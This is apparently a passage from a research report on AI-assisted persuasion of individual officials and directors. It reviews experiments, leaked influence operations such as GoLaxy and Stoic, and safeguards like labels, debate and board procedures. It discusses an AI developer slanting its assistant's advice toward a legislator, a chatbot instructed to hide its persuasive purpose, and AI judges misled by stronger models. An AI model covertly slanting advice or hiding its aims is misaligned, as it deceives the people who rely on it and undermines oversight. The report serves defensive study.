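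The director has firm views on debt, so she might react to debt figures as the councillors did, and to evidence about the rival's customers as the mayors did.

### Officials compared with the public

Ordinary Danes misread the figures in largely the same way as their councillors. Vivalt and Coville also ran their experiment on online workers and found no significant difference between the workers' biases and those of the professionals. This similarity appears to be common. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz re-examined an analysis of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 percent, and this result held in many of their checks. Some real differences could still have gone undetected, because comparisons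 with few officials can detect only large ones.

Holding office therefore doesn't seem to make people much better at judging evidence. If officials are harder to persuade, it is probably more because of their situation, such as having advisers and being wary of lobbyists. The lobbying experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it. The explanation also implies that results from members of the public are a better guide to how an official responds when she reads alone, from a source she trusts, than when she listens to a lobbyist.

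### Which results carry over to AI

Officials can learn from evidence without a human persuader. In the first Brazilian experiment, they worked privately on a tablet, and a chatbot could show them the same studies. Their biases in reading evidence should also persist when a chatbot presents it, because those biases don't depend on a human presenter. AI can also supply expertise that legislators lack. The legislature where the staffer's briefings raised support had few staff, and a model can now summarise a pending bill in minutes.

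Other results depended on things a model doesn't have, such as a person to host the dinner. The word "donors" helped secure access because donors have money, and letters from voters presumably work because voters can remove a legislator from office. A model can write a letter as if it were a voter, but the imitation fails if the office checks the name and address. Cues from colleagues rest on years of working together, which nobody has done with a lobbyist's chatbot.

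The executive already has most of what the model lacks. He can take the director to dinner or ask one of his three supporters on the board to talk to her. AI adds better content, but content had no detectable effect when lobbyists delivered it. Perhaps the lobbyists' one-page reports were too weak to overcome legislators' caution, and a much better argument would succeed. The director's expertise may be a limited defence against such an argument, since knowledge of an issue narrowed AI's lead among the public by less than a quarter. Her suspicion of the executive's motives may protect her more, and a stronger model wouldn't remove it.

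An insider at an AI developer might avoid that suspicion by using an AI assistant that fills the role of a staffer rather than a lobbyist. A legislative office with few staff has an obvious reason to ask an assistant what a bill would do. If legislators trust the answer as they would a neutral colleague's, they may also accept any slant the developer has trained into the assistant. How much they trust such answers is a separate question from how well a model argues. A legislator might discount the assistant's answer about a bill to regulate AI because she remembers that its developer has a stake in the outcome, but she would have little reason to do so for a tax bill that affects the developer less visibly.

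## Documented attempts to influence particular officials and directors

Unlike the lobbyists in the field experiments, people who try to influence an official for their own ends don't let researchers choose whom they approach. Their attempts come to light mostly through leaks, lawsuits, journalism and reports from companies whose products they misused. In the known cases, governments, firms and one congressional aide used AI to collect information on named politicians or to write messages aimed at them. There is no documented case of AI changing a decision by tailoring an argument to one official or director.

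### The GoLaxy profiles

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former head of the US Defense Digital Service who now advises Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of documents in Mandarin, some with photographs of prominent Americans. He studied them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. An employee upset about wages and working conditions seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

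Accounts differ on how many members of Congress the company profiled. The New York Times, whose reporters reviewed the documents, counts 117 current and former members. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports at least 117 sitting members and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which had more than 500 members and sat from 2021 to 2023. Someone may have confused the number of people with the number of the Congress. According to the Times, every representative listed in the documents was a Republican, which would be odd if they covered the whole Congress. Goldstein and Benson have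 since released the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so anyone who reads Mandarin can check who is listed.

The documents don't show how detailed the American profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. More is known about its 170 files on Taiwanese politicians, which record party, career, birthplace, residence, education and religion, and include a short biography. Most of this is information an encyclopedia entry would contain, and it is much less than the chief executive knows about the undecided director.

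GoLaxy's plans for sorting people are more relevant to influencing a single person. One project was to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and classify the people in them as hardline, friendly, swing or objective, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. Another part of the system could answer questions such as which politicians in the parties friendlier to Beijing hold institutional choke points. Both kinds of information would help someone looking for a pivotal member. But the stated purpose of the four groups was to link their members to divisive campaigns, so GoLaxy may have wanted even the swing figures as material for propaganda aimed at the public.

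The evidence that GoLaxy tailors persuasion to individuals is thin. The Record describes AI personas made for a single target and already at work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in their own essay (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025) that the documents contain no specific examples of the personas' conversations. One plan called for at least 100 personas and ten scripted scenarios, which sounds more like a set of standard characters. The material describing the system was apparently a pitch to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies exaggerate in pitches. Even in the pitch, GoLaxy admitted it had trouble creating large numbers of convincing fake accounts without the platforms noticing.

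GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and called the Times's information "misinformation". It said it relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially collect data on US officials. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025), but former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming the company's partnerships with Chinese intelligence. These officials had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States. The profiles therefore seem likely to exist, but nobody has shown that GoLaxy used one to persuade the person it describes.

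### A staffer's program for watching Congress

Profiling a legislature takes far fewer resources than a state-backed company has. In November 2026, The Washington Sun found the code for a program called Caucus Pulse in a public repository. A staffer of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, had built it largely with Anthropic's model Claude. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the program downloaded posts from hundreds of X accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists, and processed 114,647 posts in about six weeks, or roughly 2,700 a day, which is more than any aide could read carefully.

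The program tracked factions among House Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries and recorded which members defended him. It also drafted one-line attacks on Republicans. A party leader could use such a record to decide whom to call before a close vote and to work out what each person would want to hear. Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. It said the staffer had run a short experiment in a personal capacity. No evidence contradicts this account. The day before the story appeared, House Democrats had nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11, so he had little need to persuade members individually.

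Jason Goldman, a former chief digital officer in the Obama White House, pointed out that collecting press clips is an established job in politics. Caucus Pulse did this job faster and for one person's benefit, and there is no sign that any lawmaker changed a position because of it. It is useful as evidence mainly because it required few resources. If a single aide can do this as an experiment, a trade association or a company's public affairs department can too.

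### Campaigns aimed at lawmakers

The best-documented attempt to influence particular legislators with AI-generated text began in October 2023, shortly after the war in Gaza began. Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs allocated about $2 million to the campaign and hired Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, according to Israeli officials and documents cited in *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The ministry denies involvement. Hundreds of fake accounts posed as American students, citizens and constituents and urged more than a dozen members of Congress to keep funding Israel's military. Many of these members were Black Democrats, including Representative Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Raphael Warnock. ChatGPT wrote many of the posts.

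Stoic chose its targets individually but hardly adapted its messages to them. When Representative Ritchie Torres posted about fire safety, one of its accounts sent an unrelated reply saying that Hamas was perpetrating the conflict. Torres was already one of the most outspoken supporters of Israel in his party, and his posts would have shown that he didn't need persuading on this point.

No evidence emerged that the campaign affected any lawmaker. *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) reports that researchers at DFRLab, a disinformation research group at the Atlantic Council, found that the accounts mostly interacted with other fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) rated this campaign and four others on a six-point scale of impact. None scored above 2, which means they were active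 on several platforms but didn't reach genuine communities. The scale is better suited to mass persuasion than to attempts to influence one person, since the campaign would still have scored 2 if a single fake constituent had changed Jeffries's mind. That seems very unlikely, however, because the posts were so careless.

Later networks also sent politicians messages that were not tailored much to them. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes accounts, with seemingly AI-generated portraits, that replied to politicians with duplicated text attacking Qatar. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026) describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts that sided with the chipmaker Nvidia on exports to China. Dozens of the accounts had replied more than 100 times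 to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours export controls, and one replied "Peabrains" to the House committee on China. Nvidia said it was trying to find out who ran the accounts.

Insulting a committee's members is unlikely to change their minds. The replies may have been meant for other readers, or to make speaking out on chip exports unpleasant. If the aim was to make speaking out unpleasant, the replies were pressure on officials, which works differently from persuasion and doesn't require a dossier of the target's beliefs. It is also unclear how much of this network's output was AI-generated.

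### Politicians in the developers' threat reports

AI developers' reports on accounts banned for misuse often name politicians, usually as the subject of a campaign and seldom as the person to persuade. The clearest example is the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against her with ChatGPT after she had criticised China on human rights. According to OpenAI's threat report of February 2026, the model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports which suggested that the operation had gone ahead with other tools. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the aim was to undermine support for Takaichi. The campaign was meant to influence the Japanese public, not to persuade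 Takaichi herself.

A smaller case in the same report is closer to persuasion of a single target, because it involved AI-written messages to individual officials. A few accounts that probably originated in China used OpenAI's models to write English emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts in business and finance to paid consultations, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*. The emails used money to attract recipients, and the AI probably contributed fluent English more than argument. There is no public evidence of how many recipients accepted, if any did.

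In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation in Latin America that used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents. Some of its activity seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing they worked for a Russian operation. An official who would distrust a lobbyist might well talk to such a researcher. But the operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and Antoniuk mentions no official who changed position because of it.

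Anthropic's report *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks* (2025) describes a firm that sold influence to several clients. The firm used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas and to decide when each one should comment, like or share. The model's part in tactical decisions was new at the time, but the audience was again the public.

Criminals and spies have also used AI to impersonate officials, a form of deception that doesn't require a good argument. In 2025, someone used a cloned voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to contact other officials. The Cipher Brief (2025) reports that the recordings deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers. But news agencies that saw the State Department's cable reported that five people were contacted in total, including the three ministers, and an official told the Associated Press that the attempts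 had failed.

### Advertisements for one reader

Two cases from before ChatGPT show that a persuader can get a message in front of one chosen person without that person knowing they were targeted. The first is from the 2017 British general election. In *Ctrl Alt Delete* (2018), Tom Baldwin, a former Labour Party communications director, writes that Jeremy Corbyn's team wanted the party to spend heavily on Facebook advertisements encouraging people to register to vote. Officials at headquarters disagreed. One told Baldwin that they had spent only about £5,000, enough for Corbyn's team and some journalists and bloggers to see the advertisements. Corbyn's team assumed that everyone else was seeing them too.

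If this is true, it is a rare example of success with a known target. The officials knew what Corbyn's circle wanted and where they would look for it, and used that knowledge to mislead them about what the party was doing, without having to argue with anyone. But the story rests on an unnamed official, who may have exaggerated, and the 2018 newspaper reports drew on Baldwin's book. It is stronger evidence that the trick was possible than that it worked as described.

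A 2021 experiment reported in *Unique on Facebook* tested whether advertisers could narrow the audience further, to one person. González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues first analysed the interests that Facebook had assigned to 2,390 users. They estimated that either 22 interests picked at random from a user's list or the four rarest would single that user out with 90 percent probability. They then ran 21 advertising campaigns aimed at three of themselves, using interests but no names or email addresses. Nine of the campaigns reached only the intended person.

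Facebook's owner, now called Meta, objected that advertisers can't see the interests it assigns to a person, so outsiders could not repeat the method. The researchers had an unusual advantage because they could look up the interests assigned to them. An executive with a dossier on a director would have to guess hers, and each wrong guess could exclude her from the advertisement's audience. He could also telephone the director, so advertising to a single user is more useful to someone who can't get a meeting, or who wants a message to look as though she came across it by chance. The experiment measured only whether the advertisement appeared, not whether it changed anyone's vote.

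### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best-known recent case of a few directors making an important decision is the removal of Sam Altman as chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI on 17 November 2023. The board had six members: Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outside directors voted for the removal, which would have failed if any one of them had refused.

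Sutskever described his part in Altman's removal under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, whom he knew well, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to those three because he feared that Altman would make the problem disappear if he found out. How much the memo changed the directors' minds is uncertain, because they had asked him for the material and already had their own doubts. Sutskever also testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

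In a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that displeased him. She said this further damaged the directors' trust in him while they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. If she is right, the attempt made his dismissal more likely. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

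Three days after the vote, Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his participation. He also signed a letter in which most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had changed his mind after intense discussions with employees and a tearful appeal from Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding. OpenAI agreed to take Altman back the day after Sutskever's post.

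Sutskever's first decision was therefore pivotal in the strict sense, but his later reversal was not, because Altman and Brockman had left the board and the three outside directors could have outvoted him. His reversal probably still hurt those directors, since he was the insider whose evidence they had relied on. The employees had no votes, but their threat did more than anything else to bring Altman back.

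This limits what the chief executive in the takeover example can gain by winning over the undecided director, whose vote settles the matter only if the lenders, shareholders and senior staff accept the result. Nobody has reported the use of AI to persuade the OpenAI directors, and Anna Brockman's appeal drew on a friendship, which a model can't supply.

### Chatbots as advisers

An official who asks a chatbot for advice gives it the access that lobbyists and fake constituents struggle to get. Asking chatbots for advice is now routine in the US Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a reprint of a 2026 Washington Post investigation, reports that both chambers allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and that the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and about half are in use.

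Legislators and their staff use AI for substantive work as well as spelling. One subcommittee used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Representative Mike Flood consulted a chatbot about private equity's purchases of family homes while working on a housing bill. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and compares it to talking to an expert who may not always be right. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI to research policy and write legislation.

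Others trust the answers less. Senator Angus King used Claude to look up wind and solar capacity during a hearing with the energy secretary, but he told Larreal (2026, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*) that one has to be careful with its analysis. Trusting the figures more than the analysis makes sense as a defence against mistakes, but it helps less against a slant, because an assistant can mislead by choosing which accurate figures to give, as the persuader in MindGames did.

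House rules forbid staff to enter constituents' information into AI tools or let AI finalise legislation. Most staff who spoke to the Post said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them. One aide gave Claude years of his text messages to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. Another office has been exploring how to feed AI its member's past statements so it can write in the member's voice. Offices like these are compiling records on their own members and contacts, and giving those records to a supplier that Congress may have to regulate.

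Experiments on the public show that a slanted assistant can influence the people it helps. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that only suggested the next few words. They didn't know the researchers had set it up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what they wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

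*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to an official's work. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. In one task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Those with a slanted chatbot shifted their budgets toward its slant, even when it went against their own party. People who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak.

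No participant's job depended on these budgets, and a real mayor would have a finance department. Both experiments also gave everyone in a group the same slant, so they provide no evidence on advice tailored to one person. They do suggest that people discount an assistant's advice less than an advocate's, which fits with the legislative staffer getting better results than the lobbyist.

No supplier is publicly known to have tailored its advice to a particular official. The most suggestive episode involves Caucus Pulse, a program built largely with Anthropic's model. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, the program produced a memo for Jeffries that recommended "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill, according to Mesa. It also suggested that he avoid repeating the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. The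 advice was a mild response to a warning about the company whose model the program used, but there is no evidence that Anthropic intended this or knew of it. A cautious political aide might have given the same advice, and the staffer's instructions could also explain it. Jeffries's office says he never used the material. He was calling for Congress to act urgently on AI that autumn.

The one clear case of an insider changing a chatbot's political answers affected all of its users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the answers were bizarre and public. A slight change in how an assistant describes one bill to one legislator would be much harder to notice. Outside testers who asked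 the same question from their own accounts would get the normal answer, and the legislator would have nothing to compare hers with.

### What goes unreported

The known cases are a biased sample of what people have tried. Somebody leaked GoLaxy's files, and Caucus Pulse came to light because its code was in a public repository. Investigators linked Stoic to its websites partly through source code its programmers had left online. More careful operators would be missing from the record, and so would most failures, since a lobbyist whose AI-written memo goes unread has no reason to tell anyone.

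By contrast, companies that sell influence exaggerate their impact. GoLaxy claims in its documents that its system had "already produced certain political effects", and Stoic advertised its AI campaigns on LinkedIn until journalists exposed it. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that there are few good examples of success. However, hardly anyone has measured whether such campaigns succeed. According to Defense One, US intelligence officials tracked foreign campaigns before the 2024 election but never assessed their effectiveness, because that would have meant searching Americans' social media posts. The Trump administration has since dismantled most of the offices that tracked such campaigns.

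Developers' reports also omit cases, though a narrower range of them. They cover only people who used the company's own service and broke its rules in a way the company could recognise. A persuader who runs an open model on his own computer doesn't appear in them. A chief executive who asks a chatbot to improve a memo to a director wouldn't appear either, since that is ordinary office work. An insider's requests might appear only in logs that the developer controls.

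The strength of the evidence from a lack of public examples depends on how often successes would be exposed. Suppose that 50 people had each used AI to change one official's decision. If each case had a 10 percent chance of exposure, the probability that none had become public would be about half a percent, so the lack of examples would be strong evidence against that many successes. If the chance were 1 percent, that probability would be about 60 percent. The chance of exposure is probably closer to 10 percent for a campaign with hundreds of fake accounts, but it may well be closer to 1 percent for a private memo that convinces its reader, because even the reader may not know that a model helped to write it.

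## Tests of measures that could protect a targeted official

The simplest protection is to tell a director that a model helped to write the executive's memo, so that she can take that into account. Researchers have tested labels and warnings on members of the public, and the results depend heavily on what the warning reveals.

### Labels and warnings

Telling readers that AI wrote a message does very little to change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this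 by only 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). Older participants may be an exception, since they reacted about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. This could matter for directors and legislators, many of whom are older, but age was one of five characteristics that the researchers checked, and the result only just reached significance.

Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another experiment it describes, the label hardly mattered because the message matched the reader's personality. A label might therefore do little to protect the director from a tailored message, but these results are mostly ratings of persuasiveness, not measured changes of opinion.

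In conversation, people usually already know that they are talking to a machine. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* moved opinions on British policies by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. It moved opinions by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These stated the position it would argue for and its method, and told it to hide its purpose. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this evidence suggests that disclosing the system's purpose is more useful.

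Disclosing the purpose doesn't always work, however. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. It remained about as effective when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. The groups were large enough that the researchers would probably have noticed if either change had halved the effect. The effect shrank substantially only when they told GPT-4 to persuade without facts or arguments. Perhaps a warning matters less when the message contains strong evidence that readers can weigh. The order to hide the purpose may also have alarmed people in the British experiment more than the purpose itself.

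*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about a chatbot's political loyalties. Its 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. Each participant saw one of four screens before GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

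| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0 to 4 scale) | Cut in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| AI systems may be biased, with no direction given | No detectable difference from the blank screen | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the party the participant opposes | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

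Even the strongest warning reduced the effect by only a little over a quarter. The share of participants who changed their minds completely fell somewhat more, from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so it seems to have made them resist the chatbot rather than simply ignore it.

The warning also made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief, even though the chatbot had been instructed to be truthful. One of the directors who oppose the purchase could use a similar warning to discredit an accurate memo.

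Warning people about tailoring also leaves most of its persuasive advantage intact. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, in which 666, 432 and 669 people rated real political advertisements from Facebook. Some of the advertisements matched the reader's level of openness, one of the Big Five traits, and half of these carried a pop-up warning about microtargeting. Matching advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.21 points higher than the others on a five-point scale of persuasiveness, and the pop-up lowered their scores by 0.03 to 0.06 points.

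Carrella and colleagues treat that drop as practically zero, but their threshold was 0.126 points, more than half of the advantage they hoped to remove. Their best estimates imply that the warning removed 12 to 37 percent of that advantage, though only one of the three drops was statistically significant. The outcome was again a rating, and a reader who is told that an advertisement was tailored to her may simply agree that it suits her.

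Even a successful warning could leave the executive with a useful advantage. In the earlier illustration, a gain of 3.7 points in the director's support raised her chance of voting yes from 40 to 69 percent. Cutting that gain by 28 percent would lower her chance to about 61 percent, and halving the gain would lower it to about 55 percent.

### Warning someone who expects to be lobbied

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* draws on a theory that a disclosure changes people's reactions when it reveals a motive they hadn't recognised, but adds little when the motive is obvious. The director already knows that the executive wants her vote, so if the theory is right, a note telling her this would have little effect.

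She would not already know, though, that a model had gone through eleven years of her speeches to choose the argument. She could also use that information better than a survey participant could, because she knows which figures to ask for and has colleagues who disagree with the executive. A specific warning might therefore work better on her than on the public. Warned participants did argue back more, which fits this idea, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not find a larger effect among people who said they knew the topic well.

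Most warnings wouldn't protect an official who heard the argument from a trusted colleague. Suppose the executive gives the model's best argument to one of his supporters on the board, who repeats it to the director over lunch. She doesn't see the label on the original memo, and her caution about the executive doesn't extend to her friend. A warning might be unusually effective at this point because the source is hidden from her, but neither the executive nor his supporter has any reason to give one. This reasoning is based on theory, as the experiments above used messages, advertisements and chatbots with no personal connection to the participants.

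### Hearing both sides

A warning makes people more suspicious of a message whether it is right or wrong, while an opposing advocate can point out which part is wrong. AI researchers have tested the use of opposing advocates because they hope people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by listening to two such systems argue. In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a factual question. The judge hears either one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, or two advisers, one arguing for each answer.

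*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that a second adviser helped when the advisers were human. The AI advisers it tested were poor at finding useful evidence, and adding a second one made no detectable difference. Later experiments used better models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known developments in science and technology.

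| Experiment | Advisers | Correct answers with one adviser | Correct answers with two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Humans | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0%, from 61.4% beforehand | 70.1%, from 63.2% beforehand |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8%, from 51.3% beforehand | 57.6%, from 41.3% beforehand |

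Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer in only 49 percent of sessions. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of all sessions with one adviser, compared with 9 percent of all sessions with two.

The newer experiment is weaker evidence because the people who heard two advisers started with less than 50 percent of their answers correct, which is worse than guessing. Part of their improvement may have been a return towards 50 percent by chance.

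Each of these experiments matched advisers of equal ability, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment did not know what the judge believed. The executive, however, may have both a dossier on the official and a better model than his opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that the side with the most capable AI could beat a rival with a stronger case. Two-sided hearings may therefore protect an official least when one side is an insider at an AI developer. Even then, a weak advocate can help by supplying an omitted fact, as in MindGames.

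Hearing an opponent can also make people easier to persuade afterwards. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them before discussing the subject with other people. They trusted it less than participants trusted other chatbots, but were more likely to change their position in the later discussion. If the director becomes more open in this way, it will help whichever colleague speaks to her next.

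### Procedures inside an institution

Board members who meet to discuss the purchase can correct each other, but discussion did not improve accuracy in a test by Carro and colleagues. They put people who had already read a debate into groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. Before the discussion, 63.0 percent of answers were correct, compared with 62.2 percent after it. When the researchers counted votes without a discussion, giving confident people more weight, the groups chose correctly 65.3 percent of the time.

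That difference is too small to show that boards should vote without talking. Everyone in a group had also read the same debate, so members had little to tell each other. A board discussion would be more useful to the director if a colleague knew something missing from the executive's memo.

Requiring the director to give written reasons exposes her reasoning to people who never received the memo, and they may notice a flaw in it. The judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues had to justify their final answers in writing, and a single misleading adviser still talked them out of a correct answer about half the time. The experiment didn't test the effect of written reasons, because every judge had to give them and none had to defend them to a critic. But it suggests that writing a justification is not enough if nobody challenges it. The executive's model could also draft the director's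 justification.

Staff can protect an official by deciding which messages reach her and checking who sent them. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which American legislators' offices answered letters written by GPT-3 almost as often as letters written by students. Screening by writing style therefore looks unreliable, and checking senders' names and addresses looks more promising. But an assistant who screens the mail can't stop an executive from telephoning the official, and may also become a target.

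Records of contacts let opponents see who has been talking to the director, so that they can ask to reply. The records also make a dishonest attempt more likely to be discovered, but they don't make an argument less persuasive. On the earlier figures, the attempt stopped being worthwhile for the executive once the chance of discovery reached one in four. There is indirect evidence that discovery would harm those responsible. People who saw the British chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

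However, an ordinary list of meetings wouldn't reveal the dossier. EU rules on political advertising come closer to what's needed, because they require advertisers who target people with personal data to explain their main criteria and logic. Those rules don't cover chatbots. Extending the idea to private memos is only a proposal, and the executive might not comply.

The director could also give the memo to an AI assistant from an independent supplier and ask what the memo leaves out. This would help against a developer that had slanted its own product. It might not help against a much stronger persuader, because the assistant can also be misled. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, its accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent after it heard a single adviser based on the more capable Claude Opus 4.5.

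Using several assistants might be safer if they come from different developers. In one of the same researchers' experiments, panels of seven AI judges discussed a question after reading a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with varied personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The judges answered factual questions without a human involved, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human director would gain from consulting such a panel.

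### A standard for acceptable influence

All of these measures can block good arguments as well as bad ones, so anyone who uses them needs a way to tell the two apart. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI model's influence with that of a *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced material, discuss the subject in small groups, question competing experts and then give their views again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

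The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls on subjects such as taxes, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 people talk to one of six AI models, either about one of those subjects or about travel. They did not instruct the models to persuade. On average, conversations about the proposals moved opinions in directions similar to those in the polls, but conversations about travel did not.

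The one difference in influence was that the deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, while the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. The six models also had very similar effects on opinion, which suggests that an assistant from an independent supplier may provide less of a second opinion than the director expects.

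DeliberationBench can't detect an attempt to manipulate one person because it compares average changes in opinion across many people. A model that misled only the director would barely change those averages. The benchmark also needs an earlier poll on the same question, which won't exist for a confidential takeover. The researchers acknowledge that a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by worse means.

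The underlying idea is easier to apply to her case. The company could ask several former directors to read the executive's memo, and several others to hear both sides and question the auditors. If the two groups reached different conclusions, the company would have reason to examine what the memo left out. Hewitt and colleagues find differences that benefit the company behind the model especially worrying. A developer lobbying its own regulator would be a clear example.

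### What developers test

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracked. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the highest risk level from the company's first framework, which described content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model could be very dangerous to one director long before it reached that level, because the executive needs to persuade only that director.

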